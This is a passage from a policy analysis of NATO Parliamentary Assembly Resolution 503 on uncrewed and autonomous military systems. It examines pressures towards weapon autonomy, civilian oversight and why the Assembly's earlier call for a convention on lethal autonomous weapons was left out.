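The report also covers how crewed and uncrewed systems work together, and the role of space and cyberspace in operating them. A drone may need satellites to navigate and a data link to receive orders, and an enemy can attack both. Armies want software that lets a drone navigate or find targets by itself partly because it reduces this dependence.

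Clement made five recommendations, which the Dutch record describes as ensuring interoperability, adaptability, ethical standards and cooperation between defence industries. Neither delegation explains what the ethical standards are, and neither mentions LAWS or a treaty in connection with the report. But each delegation summarises the report in one paragraph, so the report itself may cover these subjects.

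The committee's next speaker, James Henry Bergeron, political adviser to the commander of NATO's Allied Maritime Command, said that uncrewed and autonomous systems raised new questions about command, control and responsibility. Five members spoke in the discussion that followed. According to the German account, they raised parliaments' role in innovation, procurement, the security of ports, the Arctic, and cooperation between civilian and military industry, but none of them took up control or responsibility.

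### Battlefield pressures towards autonomy

The Australian Army Research Centre describes drones as combining two long trends, towards more precise weapons and towards robotics and autonomy. Together these trends have produced a cheap weapon that kills at a distance without endangering its operator. A remotely piloted drone already has these advantages, so the case for letting it choose its own targets has to be based mainly on jamming, numbers and speed.

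The farther from the target an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, the more reason an army has to make the drone autonomous. Homing software is enough if the link fails only near the target. If it fails much earlier, the operator may never see a target to choose, and the army must either find another way to keep the link or let the drone search by itself. Armies can also avoid radio jamming without autonomy by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, as both sides have done in Ukraine.

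Using many drones creates a different problem. An army that gives every drone its own pilot can fly only as many as it has trained pilots. If one person supervises twenty drones, each gets less attention. That person is still in the loop but has weaker control, and may end up approving whatever strikes the software proposes.

Large attacks put even more pressure on the defender. The French Sénat found that armed groups and states have used drones to saturate air defences in the Red Sea since 2023 and in the clashes that followed Israeli and American strikes on Iranian targets in 2026. Attackers with limited means forced defenders with advanced systems to spend far more on interception than the drones had cost. As a hypothetical example, if a drone costs €30,000 and an interceptor €1 million, an attack by 100 drones costs €3 million to launch and €100 million to stop with one interceptor per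 drone.

The attacker does not need LAWS for this, since a drone can fly to coordinates that a person chose in advance. The defender has to detect, sort and engage many objects within minutes, so it has a much stronger reason to automate. Bergeron told the committee that Russia's use of drone swarms and AI-supported systems was increasing pressure to innovate, and that NATO needed cheaper countermeasures, including some that use AI.

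This difference matters for regulation because supervised defences against drones raise fewer legal problems than munitions that search for human targets, even if the software is similar. The Sénat's full report has a section on the increasing automation of weapon systems. Resolution 503 treats uncrewed systems as one category and does not distinguish between forms of autonomy the Assembly would accept and those it would not.

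### Law and speed in the preamble

In paragraph 4 of Resolution 503, published in *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025), the NATO Parliamentary Assembly compares drone attacks to a "financial and industrial denial-of-service attack", a reference to disabling a website by flooding it with requests. In paragraph 5 it cautions that international law and "ethical and legally binding rules of engagement" must not "be overlooked to meet demands of rapid deployment".

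Rules of engagement are the orders that tell troops when, and against whom, they may use force. They bind soldiers, but the authorities that issue them can change them, so "legally binding" here does not refer to a treaty on LAWS. They are also written for people to apply. A soldier can follow an order to fire only at people who show hostile intent, but an autonomous weapon can do so only if engineers define "hostile intent" in terms its sensors can measure, or if the commander uses it only where the question of intent will not arise. The Assembly does not address this difficulty.

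The warning is most useful when read with paragraph 6, where the Assembly applauds Ukraine's online marketplace for military technology. Soldiers can order what they need when they need it, which moves procurement decisions to the front line. The Assembly wants Allies to learn from this. In request (d), it asks for structures that can keep up with rapid cycles of "measures, counter-measures and counter-counter-measures", direct contact between soldiers and developers, and 3D printers near the front.

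Most Allies have a treaty obligation to check whether a new weapon is lawful when they develop or acquire it. This is harder for a drone whose software changes every few weeks than for a missile that stays the same for twenty years, especially if one of the changes lets the drone attack without an operator's approval. Paragraph 5 recognises that speed can come at the expense of legal checks, but none of the requests deals with reviewing weapons after an update.

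The word "autonomy" appears only once in Resolution 503. In paragraph 7, the Assembly strongly supports NATO's efforts to encourage innovation, including the 2026 focus on "autonomy and unmanned systems" at DIANA, the Alliance's programme for speeding up defence innovation. The resolution thus presents autonomy as something for Allies to develop and sets no limit on how far they should develop it.

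### The eight requests

Only request (a) mentions civilian oversight. In it, the Assembly asks governments to advance joint work on uncrewed systems "while being cognisant of" operational, ethical and legal challenges, "including civilian oversight". This asks governments only to keep oversight in mind. The news release used firmer wording, reporting that Clement called on Allies to strengthen innovation and cooperation while "ensuring" civilian oversight.

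Civilian oversight is also different from human control. It usually means that ministers and parliaments supervise the armed forces, for example by approving budgets and questioning commanders. A parliament with full oversight could approve a munition that selects its own targets, or it could insist on human approval for every strike. The resolution gives it no standard to apply.

Request (f) repeats request (e) of Resolution 495. The Assembly asks for a coherent strategic framework across NATO and its members, so that governance keeps pace with technology and ethical and legal guidelines take effect "on the ground". This is the strongest request about law and ethics in Resolution 503 because it concerns what troops do rather than what governments are aware of. But its effect depends on the guidelines, and NATO's existing principles set no minimum level of human control.

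The other six requests are mainly about making uncrewed systems work within the Alliance:

- In (b) and (c), the Assembly asks for clearer military concepts, common standards and the use of uncrewed systems in all Allied exercises. It also wants them to be compatible with civilian air traffic in peacetime.
- In (d) and (e), it asks for faster innovation and production, fewer barriers to defence trade and more industrial cooperation with partners such as Ukraine.
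- In (g) and (h), it asks governments to fit uncrewed systems into NATO's defence planning and to use them alongside crewed forces.

Resolution 495 was also mostly about adopting technology, but it included requests on regulating military AI and supporting universal norms for its use. Resolution 503 contains no similar requests. A government could carry out all eight of the resolution's requests while buying LAWS and opposing any new international rules on them.

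### Why the convention is missing

The simplest explanation is that the two resolutions have different subjects, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The 2024 resolution was about AI, and it called for a convention on the use of AI in LAWS. Resolution 503 is about vehicles without crews, many of which a person pilots throughout. Its requests on airspace, exercises and trade barriers would make sense even if no drone could select a target. However, the Assembly also chose to discuss law, ethics and rules of engagement, and it praised a programme focused on autonomy, so a sentence on LAWS would have fitted easily into paragraph 5.

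The Assembly may also have considered its position settled and seen no need to repeat it. Resolution 503 does not withdraw or contradict the call for a convention, so a legislator can still cite that call. However, the Assembly often repeats positions it considers important. In 2025, it affirmed Ukraine's path to NATO membership in both of its spring declarations and again in Resolution 502. The drafters of Resolution 503 also reused a request from the 2024 text, so they presumably had that text in front of them when they left out the call for a convention.

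A third possibility is that priorities had shifted towards getting drones and defences against them into service. Russia's violations of Allied airspace, which the Assembly condemned in Resolution 502 on the same day, made this more pressing. The spring declaration to NATO's summit in The Hague made 32 requests, including one for an ambitious plan to adopt new technology faster, but none concerned autonomous weapons. The questions to Bergeron followed the same pattern. But priorities may not have shifted much, since faster adoption was already the main theme in 2024 and the convention had never appeared among the requests.

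There is no sign that members argued over the omission. The German record names two legislators who proposed amendments to the draft, and neither amendment, as described there, concerned LAWS. Turhan Comez of Türkiye wanted more precise security objectives, and Mike Turner of the United States wanted additions on industrial cooperation. According to the same record, a government shutdown had kept the American delegation from travelling, so Turner presumably submitted his proposal in writing.

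Clement probably left out a treaty on AI because he was writing about drones, and no member seems to have cared enough about the treaty to add it. The omission is weak evidence of opposition to a convention, but it suggests that support for one was not strong enough to carry over from one resolution to the next.

### The 2026 programme and sessions

The committee planned three reports for 2026, which according to abstracts published by the NATO Parliamentary Assembly cover research security, directed energy weapons and the financing of defence innovation. None was about autonomous weapons. Clement was the rapporteur for the financing report, on the difficulty young companies have in getting from a prototype to a long-term government contract.

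The report on directed energy weapons, by Zan Mahnic of Slovenia, is the closest to the subject. These weapons use lasers or microwaves to disable drones, and the abstract presents them as an answer to its being "cheap to attack and expensive to defend". They could make defending cheaper because they don't fire expensive missiles, but they would not give an operator more time to decide. A crew facing fifty drones would still want software to choose which to shoot first, which raises the question of human control, although the abstract does not mention it.

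NATO's governments have moved in the direction that Resolution 503 recommended, though the resolution may not have influenced them. In a text of 7 July 2026, NATO (2026) called drones a decisive factor on the battlefield and said that Allies were rapidly expanding their ability to "produce, operate and neutralise drones at scale".

The Assembly held its 2026 annual session in Berlin from 20 to 23 November. On 21 November, the CCW's members agreed to work on an instrument on LAWS, which left the Assembly two days to respond during the session. News reports described other priorities. УНН's *У Берліні розпочалася сесія ПА НАТО* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, listed air defence, defence budgets, infrastructure and support for Ukraine as topics for discussion, and Euronews' *Berlin* (2026) led with a call for Europe to rearm. NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, spoke to the session about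 defence investment, industrial production, Ukraine and the resilience of societies, according to The Brussels Times' *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly speech* (2026).

Such coverage shows what dominated the session, but not whether the adopted texts mention autonomous weapons. The 2024 call for a convention was a single sentence in a preamble, which a news report could easily have missed too.
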